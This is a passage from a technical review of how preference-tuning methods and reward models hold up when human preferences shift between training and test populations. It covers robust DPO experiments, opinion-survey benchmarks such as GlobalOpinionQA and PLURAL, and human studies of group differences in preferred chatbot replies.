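| No shift | 86.87 / 77.78 | 86.95 / 85.12 | 88.75 / 86.19 | 90.57 / 87.55 |
| Group | 81.80 / 76.15 | 84.61 / 81.65 | 88.23 / 83.44 | 89.11 / 83.50 |
| Prompt | 83.17 / 76.98 | 85.47 / 82.56 | 87.81 / 85.43 | 89.14 / 86.70 |
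| Preference | 82.93 / 78.16 | 85.44 / 82.34 | 86.91 / 81.42 | 88.25 / 81.31 |
| Combined | 82.60 / 76.40 | 85.25 / 79.94 | 87.44 / 82.61 | 88.31 / 83.19 |

TPO has a higher average than plain DPO in every row. But the simulated shifts lowered plain DPO's accuracy only a little, especially with Llama, where the combined shift reduced its average from 88.75% to 87.44%. Reversing the weights alone lowered it slightly more, by 1.84 points. Randomly flipping about 2.4% of the labels on the same pairs would produce a loss of that size. A real difference between two countries could easily be larger.

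The loss may have been so small because of how the pairs were made. The best of eight continuations is likely to be full of emotion and the worst to be flat, so their order can stay the same whichever emotion has more weight. Choosing the best and worst by the new weights would also select different pairs for the test, so the change in accuracy may not come from the labels alone.

Two of the shifts are weaker than their names suggest. Each prompt is the first four tokens of a text, so many prompts probably contain none of the six listed words and stay unchanged. The six groups are clusters of similar text rather than groups of people, and one scoring formula labels all six, so preferences don't differ between them. Changing their shares changes the mix of texts in the test, which is closer to a prompt shift than to the arrival of users with other tastes, and worst-group accuracy is accuracy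 on the hardest kind of text.

### What TPO's gains consist of

Jian and Yang ran the same comparison on larger Qwen and Llama models. Subtracting plain DPO's average accuracy from TPO's gives the advantage with and without the combined shift, in percentage points:

| Base model | Plain DPO's loss under the shift | TPO's advantage, no shift | TPO's advantage, combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.27 | 0.08 | 2.65 |
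| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.68 | 1.09 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.31 | 1.82 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.81 | 5.31 | 5.23 |

TPO's advantage over plain DPO grows under the shift with the Qwen models, as it should for a robust method, but not with the Llama models. On the larger Llama model, TPO beats DPO by about five points with or without the shift, which again looks like better training in general.

Jian and Yang also tested each part of TPO separately. On the small Qwen model, the part that guards against changed prompts helped more under the preference and group shifts than the parts designed for those shifts. Under the preference shift, it raised average accuracy by 2.09 points over plain DPO, while the part that guards against changed preferences raised it by only 0.35. Under the group shift, it raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points, while the group part, which is equivalent to group-robust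 preference optimization, raised it by 0.6. These are averages of three runs, and the worst-group figures vary by up to about two points from run to run. Still, the prompt part seems to help for some reason other than the shift it was designed for, perhaps because adding small disturbances to the prompts during training reduces overfitting.

The study includes an independent test of Wasserstein DPO. On the small Qwen model, it was 2.0 points less accurate than plain DPO without a shift and 1.6 points more accurate under the combined shift, which is the trade-off expected of a robust method. On the small Llama model, it was less accurate than plain DPO in both cases, by 1.2 and 0.7 points respectively. Jian and Yang chose the settings for all methods using data without any shift, so the comparison is fair. The results suggest that the benefit of Wasserstein DPO depends on the base model, even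 on a task much like the one its inventors used.

### Changed datasets and flipped labels

Mandal and colleagues used existing datasets instead of designing a shift. They trained models with two and seven billion parameters on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested them on HHH-Alignment and MT Bench, which were built for other purposes. They report that robust training improved results on the new datasets for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning, with the largest gains on reasoning tasks.

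One advantage of this over mixing scores is that the experimenters didn't create the difference between training and test data themselves. But the prompts, candidate answers and labelling rules all change at once, so a gain on reasoning questions is probably better evidence that a method handles unfamiliar tasks than that it handles people with different tastes.

Other experiments corrupt the training labels and keep the test labels clean. Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO mainly for resistance to noisy preferences. Jian and Yang swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% to 40% of their training pairs. When they swapped pairs at random, a method designed for random errors did best. When they swapped the pairs with the largest score differences, TPO did best at the higher swap rates.

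Randomly flipping labels creates a gap between training and test preferences, but the flips follow no pattern. People in another country would presumably disagree with the annotators more on some subjects than on others. A method can therefore learn to discount isolated odd labels and still fail when preferences differ consistently.

### Preferences written into the prompt

A model can also fail because it doesn't recognize what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark to test whether reward models adapt their scores to different preferences. It contains 1,097 cases from chat, writing, reasoning and safety, which they built in three steps:

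1. Language models wrote four answers to the same request in clearly different styles. The styles varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each.
2. A language model compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that answer the best choice.
3. Language models paraphrased every prompt twice, which made twelve prompts per case.

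In one case, the prompts ask what "armed robbery" means. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which calls for the short, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for a community workshop with teenagers, which calls for the long, casual one.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including language models that they prompted to act as judges. The most accurate, Qwen3-235B, picked the intended answer from four options in 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen3-235B is a large general model that ranked all four answers at once, and it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt in only 16.34% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained to give scores, was nearly as accurate at 49.16% and gave the same ranking for all three wordings in 57.95% of cases.

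The benchmark also compares two versions of the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The version trained as a reward model found the intended answer 39% of the time. The version tuned with DPO, using its own log-probabilities as scores, did so 31% of the time, not far above chance. This gives developers reason to doubt that tuning with DPO will make a model adapt to users who state their wishes.

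By this report's definitions, however, RMGAP varies the prompts and keeps preferences fixed. Nearly everyone, in any country, would choose the version written for teenagers if the prompt mentioned a workshop with teenagers. By contrast, a user in Recife rarely describes Brazilian tastes when asking a question.

The intended answers are also largely the judgement of language models. Two models reviewed the cases, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. Without a measure of how often people agree with the intended answers, we don't know how far 49% is below the best possible score. Zhou and Li acknowledge that generated text may be less varied than human writing, and that the benchmark is only in English and leaves out cultural context.

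### The case for simulation

Despite these weaknesses, simulation has two advantages. The experimenter knows the correct label for every pair at every weight, which is never true of human preferences, so careless or inconsistent annotators can't be the reason a method fails. The experimenter can also raise the weight in small steps to find where plain DPO starts to fail. A study of two countries can't do this, because the difference between their preferences is fixed.

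Simulated experiments are also cheaper than tests with people. Xu and colleagues ran each emotion experiment on a single graphics processor, and a scoring program can label as many pairs as the test needs. Showing that an advantage grows between two human populations would take an estimated 135 people in each, under favourable assumptions. A researcher can therefore try dozens of methods and settings in simulation and take only the best to human judges. A method that can't cope with a simulated shift of the kind it was designed for is a poor candidate for human testing.

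Success is harder to interpret, because the experimenter chooses which way preferences move and how far. A robust method can look good because the chosen shift falls within its radius. Simulated populations are also unnaturally uniform when one formula decides every label. Accuracy near 90% is possible in Jian and Yang's benchmark because its labels contain no disagreement. Disagreement among real annotators would make the highest achievable accuracy well below that.

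### Making a simulated shift realistic

Both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang chose their weights themselves rather than fitting them to a measured difference between populations. An experimenter could fit the weights using judgements from two countries on the same prompts and answers. At a minimum, this would mean measuring the share of answer pairs on which the two countries' majorities differ. If they differed on 10% of pairs, the experimenter could adjust the weights until the simulated shift also reversed about 10%.

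Matching the direction takes more work. Let $s(x,y)$ be the list of scores that a reward model such as ArmoRM gives an answer, one for each objective. For each country $c$, the experimenter would look for the weights $w_c$ that best predict its people's choices:

$$P_c(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \sigma\big(w_c \cdot [\,s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

If Brazilians cared more about coherence and less about brevity than Americans, the two countries' weights would differ accordingly. The experimenter could then label training data with the American weights and test data with the Brazilian ones. Drawing each label at random from the probabilities these weights give, instead of always choosing the likelier answer, would reproduce disagreement within each country. The experimenter should grade the trained models' own answers with a different reward model, so that a method can't score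 higher by exploiting quirks of the reward model that labelled its data.

Some of the human judgements should be held out of the fit as a check. If the Brazilian weights predict the held-out Brazilian choices no better than the American weights do, the scores do not capture how preferences differ between the two countries, and neither would a simulation built on them.

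## Opinion surveys turned into preference tests

Simulated shifts can produce as many labels as an experimenter wants, but they don't sample a second population, as opinion surveys do. The Integrated Values Survey (IVS), which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Nearly every country in the IVS has at least 1,000 respondents, while PRISM has nine from India. Agarwal and colleagues, who built their PLURAL dataset on the IVS, note that its samples are nationally representative and that trained interviewers collect the answers in person. The records include sex, age and education. All respondents get the same questions and answer options, as in the common-items design, although translation may change what a question means.

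These tests usually use GlobalOpinionQA, which Anthropic released in 2023. It contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with the share of people in each country who chose each option. No question has answers from every country. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a version with 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs, or about 14 countries per question. The dataset gives only national shares, so researchers can hold out a country such as Japan to test a method, but they can't hold out a group within it, such as Japanese people over 60.

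Survey respondents did not compare two chatbot replies, so researchers have to convert their answers into preference records. Every way of doing so adds an assumption.

### From answer shares to a preference pair

Suppose a survey asks whether adult children have a duty to take in an elderly parent, and two countries answer as follows (the figures are invented):

| | A) Strongly agree | B) Agree | C) Disagree | D) Strongly disagree |
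|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Country 2 | 10% | 25% | 40% | 25% |

Ramesh and colleagues convert such a question in three steps:

1. They write a prompt that names the country, asks for the opinion of people there and lists the lettered options.
2. They take the country's most common answer as the preferred one, which is A for Country 1 and C for Country 2.
3. They pick one of the other options at random as the rejected answer.

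A record from Country 1 might then show A preferred to D, and one from Country 2 might show C preferred to B. Each answer in these records is a single letter.

This conversion discards the share of people who chose each option. Option C wins in Country 2 with 40% of the answers, and it would get the same label with 95%. Because the labels contain no disagreement, a model can in principle reach 100% accuracy while giving an answer that 60% of people in Country 2 did not choose.

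A researcher could keep the shares by drawing each label at random. If $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$, the natural rule is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log p_i$ as the score of each option. Under this rule, "disagree" beats "agree" 62% of the time in Country 2 and 30% of the time in Country 1, a preference shift on identical answers. But the rule assumes that people who chose neither option would split in the same proportions, and that is doubtful when the options have an order. The 45% of Country 1 who strongly agree would surely take "agree" over "disagree", and if those who strongly disagree made the opposite choice, "disagree" would get 20%, not 30%.

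### Five countries in training and in the test

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA for an early test of robust preference training on real survey data from different countries. They took records from Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712), and used them to tune Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They first trained the model to output each country's most common answer, then compared identity preference optimization (IPO) with a group-robust version of it. IPO, the baseline, is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed score gap between the two answers, even when every label agrees. The group-robust version gives more weight to the country with the highest loss.

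Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy on the test questions, and the five countries' losses were closer together. Ramesh and colleagues report these results only as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

The plots number the countries instead of naming them. Groups 2 and 5 did worst, and they were already behind before preference training. If the numbers follow the paper's list of countries, these groups are Egypt and Japan. In that case, scarce data would not explain Japan's poor result, because Japan has the most data. The team concludes that these two groups are harder for the base model.

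Synthetic experiments in the same paper help explain when the weighting matters. They used 300 comparisons from two groups with mirror-image preferences. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size worked almost as well as robust training. When one group was also harder to learn, robust training generally did better, though in one set-up robust IPO overfitted and made larger errors than plain IPO. For the real countries, the paper compares robust IPO only with plain IPO.

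Small test sets and different training schedules limit what we can conclude from the country experiment. The team used 10% of the data for testing, which is about 57 records for Egypt and 71 for Japan. An accuracy of 75% on 57 records is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The team lowered plain IPO's learning rate when the average validation loss stopped improving, and robust IPO's when the worst-group loss stopped improving. Some of the gain for the worst group may come from this difference rather than from the group weights.

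More important for preference shift, all five countries supplied training data, so the experiment tests whether a method can balance groups seen in training, which is a group-mixture shift at most. Some test questions may not have been new either. If the team split the data record by record, a question in Japan's test set could have appeared in training with Egypt's answer. To test a new population, the team could have trained on four countries and tested on the fifth. With the country's name in the prompt, the model would then have to rely on what Gemma-2B had learned about that country from its general training.

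### Later uses of GlobalOpinionQA

An earlier paper, *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), came closer to testing unfamiliar groups. It trains an extra module on some groups so that the module can adapt to another group from a few of that group's answers. In a test on individual Americans, the module was trained on 40% of the people and tested on the other 60%. The country tests used three different splits of the groups, and the method beat the second-best one by 8.4% on average. Fewer than ten example answers improved the match for Nigeria. This is useful to a company that can run a small survey in a new country, but it does not show that a model can handle a country from which it has no data, which is the goal of distributionally robust methods.

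*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) looks at the shares that the conversion to pairs throws away. It tunes GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, two older open models, to reproduce the spread of opinion in the United States and Pakistan. The distance below is zero when the model's answers match the country's shares:

| Training method | US, GPT-2 | US, Pythia | Pakistan, GPT-2 | Pakistan, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
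| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.261 | 0.122 | 0.263 | 0.126 |
| Plain DPO | 0.385 | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.328 |
| The paper's method | 0.188 | 0.068 | 0.187 | 0.083 |

In all four cases, plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. In one example, DPO gave the opinion that 56% of people held, while the new method gave one held by 8%. This fits the earlier calculation for the firm script. A test that counts only the most common answer would not detect this failure.

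*A-IPO* (2025) tries to make survey material look more like conversation. It treats each answer option as a distinct opinion, writes conversational data around it, and forms preference pairs according to the opinion shares. It does this only for the United States, so the result cannot show differences between countries.

### PLURAL

Agarwal and colleagues went further with PLURAL by starting from individuals' answers. The team sorted the IVS questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal identity, such as belief in God. Two authors labelled the groups independently, agreed on 80% of them, and then reviewed the doubtful cases. The team then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the population by sex, age and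 education.

For each person and question group, a language model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. It wrote five scenarios in which that person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with one reply that fitted the survey answers and one that opposed them. A second prompt expanded both replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. In one record, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and recommends an official complaint.

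Each person has five scenarios for each of 41 question groups, or 205 records. That makes 410,000 records for all 2,000 people, somewhat fewer than the roughly 500,000 the paper reports. The team checked 50 records by hand and found 98% faithful to the survey answers. The mistakes they noticed included a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of five countries. They tested the copies with a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and attitudes to hierarchy, based on a survey of over 17,300 middle managers. Each copy answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. They measured error as the average distance between a copy's nine scores and its country's.

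Tuning reduced the error in every country, by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. Telling the untuned model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. On two Qwen models, which the team tested for Brazil alone, tuning reduced the error by 6 to 7%. For India, the team also compared PLURAL with records that the same pipeline produced from invented Indian personas:

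| Training data for India | Records | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.304 | |
| Invented personas | about 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Part of PLURAL | 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All PLURAL records for India | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The real survey answers therefore add something beyond what a language model already associates with India. But most of the improvement may not be specific to India. The true profiles of the five countries differ by 0.494 on average, but those of the five tuned models differ by only 0.089. The paper acknowledges that the models preserve about 18% of the real variation. If the Indian and Japanese models are a typical distance apart, the Japanese model's error for India can be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.03. Even that error would be 21% better than the untuned model's, so training on Japanese records instead would produce about three quarters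 of the improvement for India.

DPO lost differences that were present in the data, as in *No Preference Left Behind*, so the dataset is probably not the cause. A simple classifier could tell which of the five countries a person came from 78% of the time using their PLURAL records, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the same records preserved up to 30% of the variation.

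### The comparison with Community Alignment

Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for comparison on Community Alignment data from only Indian or only Brazilian annotators. To make the comparison fair, they used only prompts that the annotators had written themselves after being instructed to raise topics that reflected their values. These models improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. Models trained on PLURAL did better in both countries, even though PLURAL had fewer records than Community Alignment for India (18,096 to 53,988) and Brazil (18,157 to 32,648).

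This is good evidence that PLURAL is better at changing the values a model expresses, but weaker evidence that it describes what Indians or Brazilians want from a chatbot. PLURAL was generated with instructions to take sides, and the GLOBE dilemmas also require a decision, so the training data resemble the test. Annotators for Community Alignment chose among replies that also differed in length, detail and tone, and learning those preferences would not improve a model's score on GLOBE. PLURAL's human evaluators mainly judged which replies were typical of a country's values, rather than which replies people would prefer to receive.

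Researchers could also use PLURAL to test preference shift by training on the American records and testing on the Brazilian ones. Each scenario currently belongs to one person, so no pair of replies has labels from both countries. The pipeline could solve this by using each country's survey answers to label a shared set of scenarios.

### Which opinions reward models match

Surveys can also test reward models without any further training. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models the questions from OpinionQA, a collection of 493 Pew questions with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. Each model scored every option as a reply to the question. The scores become shares through the same exponential formula as in the Bradley-Terry model:

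$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 to the four options on elderly parents. It ranks them in the same order as Country 1, and the option it scores highest is the least popular answer in Country 2. The formula turns the scores into shares of 51%, 31%, 11% and 7%.

Yang measures the match by how far one would have to move these shares along the scale to reproduce the real ones. With $N$ options, and $F(k)$ for the combined share of the first $k$ options,

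$$\text{match} = 1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big|F_{\text{model}}(k)-F_{\text{group}}(k)\big|$$

A perfect match scores 1. The example scores 0.97 for Country 1 and 0.65 for Country 2. For options without an order, Yang uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, as does *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026). That paper left New Zealand and Israel out of its survey test because baseline models had done better there on another measure.

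The result depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. Tripling all four scores leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the match with Country 1 from 0.97 to 0.80. Comparing groups within one reward model is therefore more informative than comparing reward models with each other. Yang also puts more weight on the relative results.

The reward models were fairly similar in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between them (1 would mean identical rankings). They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and also did well for people with incomes below $30,000. They matched some religious groups and people at either political extreme less well.

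Some of this pattern could arise even if the models favored no answer. A reward model that gave all four options the same score would match Country 2 at 0.90 and Country 1 at 0.77, because opinion in Country 2 is more divided. People at each political extreme probably agree with one another more than moderates do, so this model would match them less well too. Adding it to the comparison would show how much of the ranking is explained by how divided each group is.

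Yang also tried to move the reward models towards particular groups by adding to the prompt a short description of the person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about the person's background with its answer. All three had statistically significant but very small effects (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without them. Yang does not isolate the reason. A plausible explanation is that preference records seldom describe the annotator, so these models never learned how a description should change a score.

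Yang ran most of the tests in 2024, and newer reward models may respond better, but Zhou and Li's 2026 benchmark suggests that the problem persists.

### Survey answers and preferred replies

The main objection to all these tests is that agreeing with a statement is different from preferring a reply. If a respondent told the interviewer that bribery can be justified, PLURAL's pipeline produces records in which the preferred reply defends bribery, but the same person might well want a chatbot to warn them about the law. Someone who believes that children must take in their parents may still prefer a reply that sets out several options, or just a shorter one.

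Many everyday requests also involve no conflict of values. If the two replies take different sides on a question of values in only 10% of comparisons, two countries with opposite values would disagree because of those values in at most 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, people choose based on length, tone and detail, and an opinion survey cannot show how countries differ in those tastes.

The defence of these tests is that values do affect some choices between chatbot replies, and that a mismatch may matter most in those choices. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study of the values people in five countries consider when they judge chatbot replies. The team took prompts from common uses of chatbots and chose four value dimensions, partly from the World Values Survey. Participants could write their own reply if none of the prepared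 ones suited them. The study supports using survey dimensions to look for differences. But it cannot show how often values determine which of two ordinary replies people prefer, because each participant saw only 14 prompts and the researchers had chosen the dimensions in advance.

Collecting survey answers and reply preferences from the same people would settle more. *AI and My Values* (2026) comes close. Its participants filled in an established values questionnaire and also chatted with a language model, which then inferred their values from the conversations. When they compared the two resulting charts without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire represented them better and 25% chose the model's version. Conversations do contain some information about people's values, but the study did not ask participants to choose between replies, so it can't show whether the questionnaire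 would have predicted their choices.

The evaluators of PLURAL did choose between replies, judging which was typical of their country and which better matched their own values. Agarwal and colleagues did not analyse the answers about the evaluators' own values, because the sample was too small to represent a population and the evaluators were not the people who had answered the IVS.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving the same people survey questions and, some days later, pairs of replies to related requests, then counting how often the survey answers predict the chosen reply. The sample would not need to be representative. With 20 pairs per person and the same within-person correlation of 0.1 as before, about 30 people would be enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from the 50% expected by guessing.

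## Human preference data from known countries and demographic groups

Opinion surveys don't show which chatbot replies people would choose. Zhang and colleagues measured these choices among 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in the YouGov survey that preceded Community Alignment. The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel advice. Each person saw a random 20 of them in a language of their country and picked the best of four replies to each.

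The team had prepared three of the four replies to differ in values, with one on each side of a conflict and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. For 70% of the requests, the conflict followed one of the two main dimensions in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and custom, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy.

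### Variation within five countries

On each dimension, choosing a secular-rational or self-expressive reply scored 1, a balanced reply 0.5, and a traditional or survival-minded reply 0. Each person's average scores on the two dimensions place them on a map with four quadrants. The scores have a single peak near the balanced point, and every country has a substantial share of people in each quadrant. A person's country is therefore a weak predictor of which replies they like, at least on these dimensions.

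Chance accounts for some of this spread and puts some people in the outer parts of the map. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the requests, each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices. Someone who picked among the three prepared replies at random would typically score about 0.15 away from the midpoint.

The team then had 21 models answer the same requests in English, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on. GPT-4o was correct 80% to 91% of the time on the prepared replies, where the right verdict was known. The averages for all 21 models were almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expressive quadrant. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model average on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension. The 59% is the share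 of people whose general outlook the models don't cover, not the share of the models' answers that people would reject.

### How the choice of annotators changes the result

PRISM offers a more practical measure of group differences, because its participants scored 21 models that a developer might have chosen from. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations, then repeated the ranking for one region at a time. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa.

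Some of these movements are probably noise, because the ranking of the top ten models was unstable in random samples of 100 people, and the regional samples are much smaller than the full one. Others may come from differences in what people talked about. Zephyr-7B, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where people could ask anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

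Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a panel from the representative American sample, gave the whole population the model that the panel rated highest, and recorded how satisfied different groups were. Repeating this many times for each kind of panel produced three main results:

- Smaller panels, of 10 to 50 people, were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less.
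- Panels of 100 men served the whole population worse than mixed panels of 100. For any level of satisfaction, a mixed panel was at least as likely to exceed it.
- Panels of 100 White people appeared to serve the whole population slightly better than mixed panels, but left non-White people worse off.

The last result shows that a developer who looks only at average satisfaction can miss a loss to the minority. White people make up most of the American sample, so a panel drawn only from them can estimate the majority's favourite more precisely, which raises the average but leaves the minority less satisfied.

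This is direct evidence that the choice of annotators affects other groups. But the panels only chose among finished models, so the experiment can't show whether preference tuning on one group's data would harm the others more or less than that choice did.

### Evidence that groups differ little

Other studies find small differences or none. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 550 people read social dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who spreads lies, and chose the preferable of two actions. One action always displayed a trait such as assertiveness or empathy. The share of choices in favour of that action hardly varied between groups:

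| Trait | United States | England | Other countries | Range across age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% | 48–51% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 46–51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 41–47% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41–43% |

Men and women differed by two points at most. The largest gap in the table is six points, on empathy, between people under 35 and those aged 45 to 54.

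These figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, however, so they can hide disagreement about individual cases. If Americans favoured the empathetic action in one half of the dilemmas and the English favoured it in the other half, both countries would have the same average while disagreeing about every case. The raters also came mostly from the United States and England, which are culturally close. The table is good evidence that no group is much more assertive or empathetic overall in the advice it prefers, but it doesn't show how often two groups would choose different answers to the same question.

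Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, and all groups rated answers from the same fixed set. The prompts all concerned gender, and a model without safety training wrote the answers, so many were objectionable. This should make differences between groups larger than in ordinary use.

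The paper reports differences as percentages from an ordinal regression, a model that predicts the odds of a higher rating. If the percentages describe odds, as is usual with this model, the differences in the share of people who give a high rating are smaller than those percentages. The last column below shows what each percentage would mean for an answer that half of the comparison group rates highly.

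| Group | Comparison group | Quality | Reported difference | Share of the group rating it highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | women | toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives | liberals | emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 | ages 18–30 | helpfulness | 41% lower | 37% |

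The regression also included country, but the effects that Ali and colleagues highlight concern gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

Raters within each group disagreed considerably. The team measured their agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. Across all five qualities, at least two raters differed on about 85% of the answers. Women often disagree with each other about the same answer, and the gap between the average man and the average woman is modest by comparison.

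### When a group label improves prediction

A difference between groups can be real and still be useless for predicting choices. Take two groups of equal size, in which shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ prefer answer 1. A model without group labels does best by predicting the overall favourite for everyone. A model with labels can predict each group's favourite, which changes nothing if both groups have the same one. If the favourites differ, with $p_A$ above one half and $p_B$ below it, the label raises accuracy by

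$$\min\big(p_A - \tfrac12,\; \tfrac12 - p_B\big)$$

For the mother-in-law question, with shares of 80% and 30%, the label raises accuracy from 55% to 75%. With shares of 59% and 52%, it doesn't raise accuracy at all. Most of the differences in Ali and colleagues' ratings are small like this, so they would change a prediction only for answers on which opinion is nearly even. The label would still improve the predicted probabilities, which matters if a developer wants to know how divided people are.

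Group labels are most useful on questions where the majorities of different groups disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these labels add little once a model has learned from a person's own ratings.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that rater details helped their models more on toxicity than on politeness. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Telling Mistral-7B a rater's political affiliation and LGBTQ status raised its agreement on toxicity from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, telling Llama-3.2-3B the rater's race lowered its agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. An attribute tended not to help when its subgroups, such as men and women, read the same words in opposite ways as signs of toxicity or politeness. This mattered more than how strongly the attribute influenced the human ratings, which did not predict whether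 it would help the models.

Some apparent group differences also come from the way researchers calculate them. Alipour and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with the average rating in each ethnic group. In one dataset, the correlation was 0.66 for White raters and 0.41 for Black raters. In another, it was 0.47 and 0.42. White raters made up 62% to 83% of the raters in each of the five datasets. An average over fewer raters is noisier, which lowers its correlation with the model's ratings, so the small number of Black raters may explain part of the gap.

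### The candidate-answer problem

Measured differences between groups may also be small because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a model had answered the mother-in-law question with four differently worded firm scripts. The 70% of people in group B who would rather talk it over with her could not express that preference. They would pick the politest or shortest script, and their records might look much like group A's.

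Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to the survey's requests by sampling repeatedly from one model, the usual way to build a preference dataset. Averaged over the 21 models, only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-minded one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably make the values more varied, because the same values can be expressed in many different wordings.

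Using several models is only a partial remedy. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, ten models from different families answered dilemmas on which people split almost evenly. On average, more than 83% of the models recommended the same action. If each model had picked one of two actions at random, the average majority would have been about 62%. The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so the 83% figure measures which way they lean and excludes any hedging.

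The share of answer sets that include a traditional answer can greatly affect the measured difference between countries. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 20% in another would choose a traditional answer whenever one was available, and their tastes are otherwise the same. If 15% of sets contain such an answer, the 40-point difference shrinks to an average of 6 points over the dataset. If 60% of sets contain one, it shrinks to 24 points. Detecting the 6-point difference would take about 16 times as many comparisons as detecting the 24-point difference.

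About 70% of PRISM's scored sets come from later turns, in which both answers come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these answers were more alike in style and content and received closer scores. They also told all the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't dominate the scores. That was sensible for comparing models, but it means PRISM can't show whether people in one country prefer much longer answers than people in another.

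### Asking for contrasting answers

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to have one model generate all the answers together. Their prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", doesn't name any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes similar answers in the set less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-minded answer from 30% to 53%.

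To find out whether this affects what a model can learn, the team took the opening prompts from PRISM and paired them with three different sets of candidate answers:

- answers sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B
- PRISM's original answers, from 21 models
- contrasting answers that Llama-3.3-70B generated together

GPT-4o then replaced the human annotators. For each of the four values, it labelled the answer that expressed the value more strongly as the preferred one. The team used these labels to steer two Llama models with four methods: examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared each tuned model with the original.

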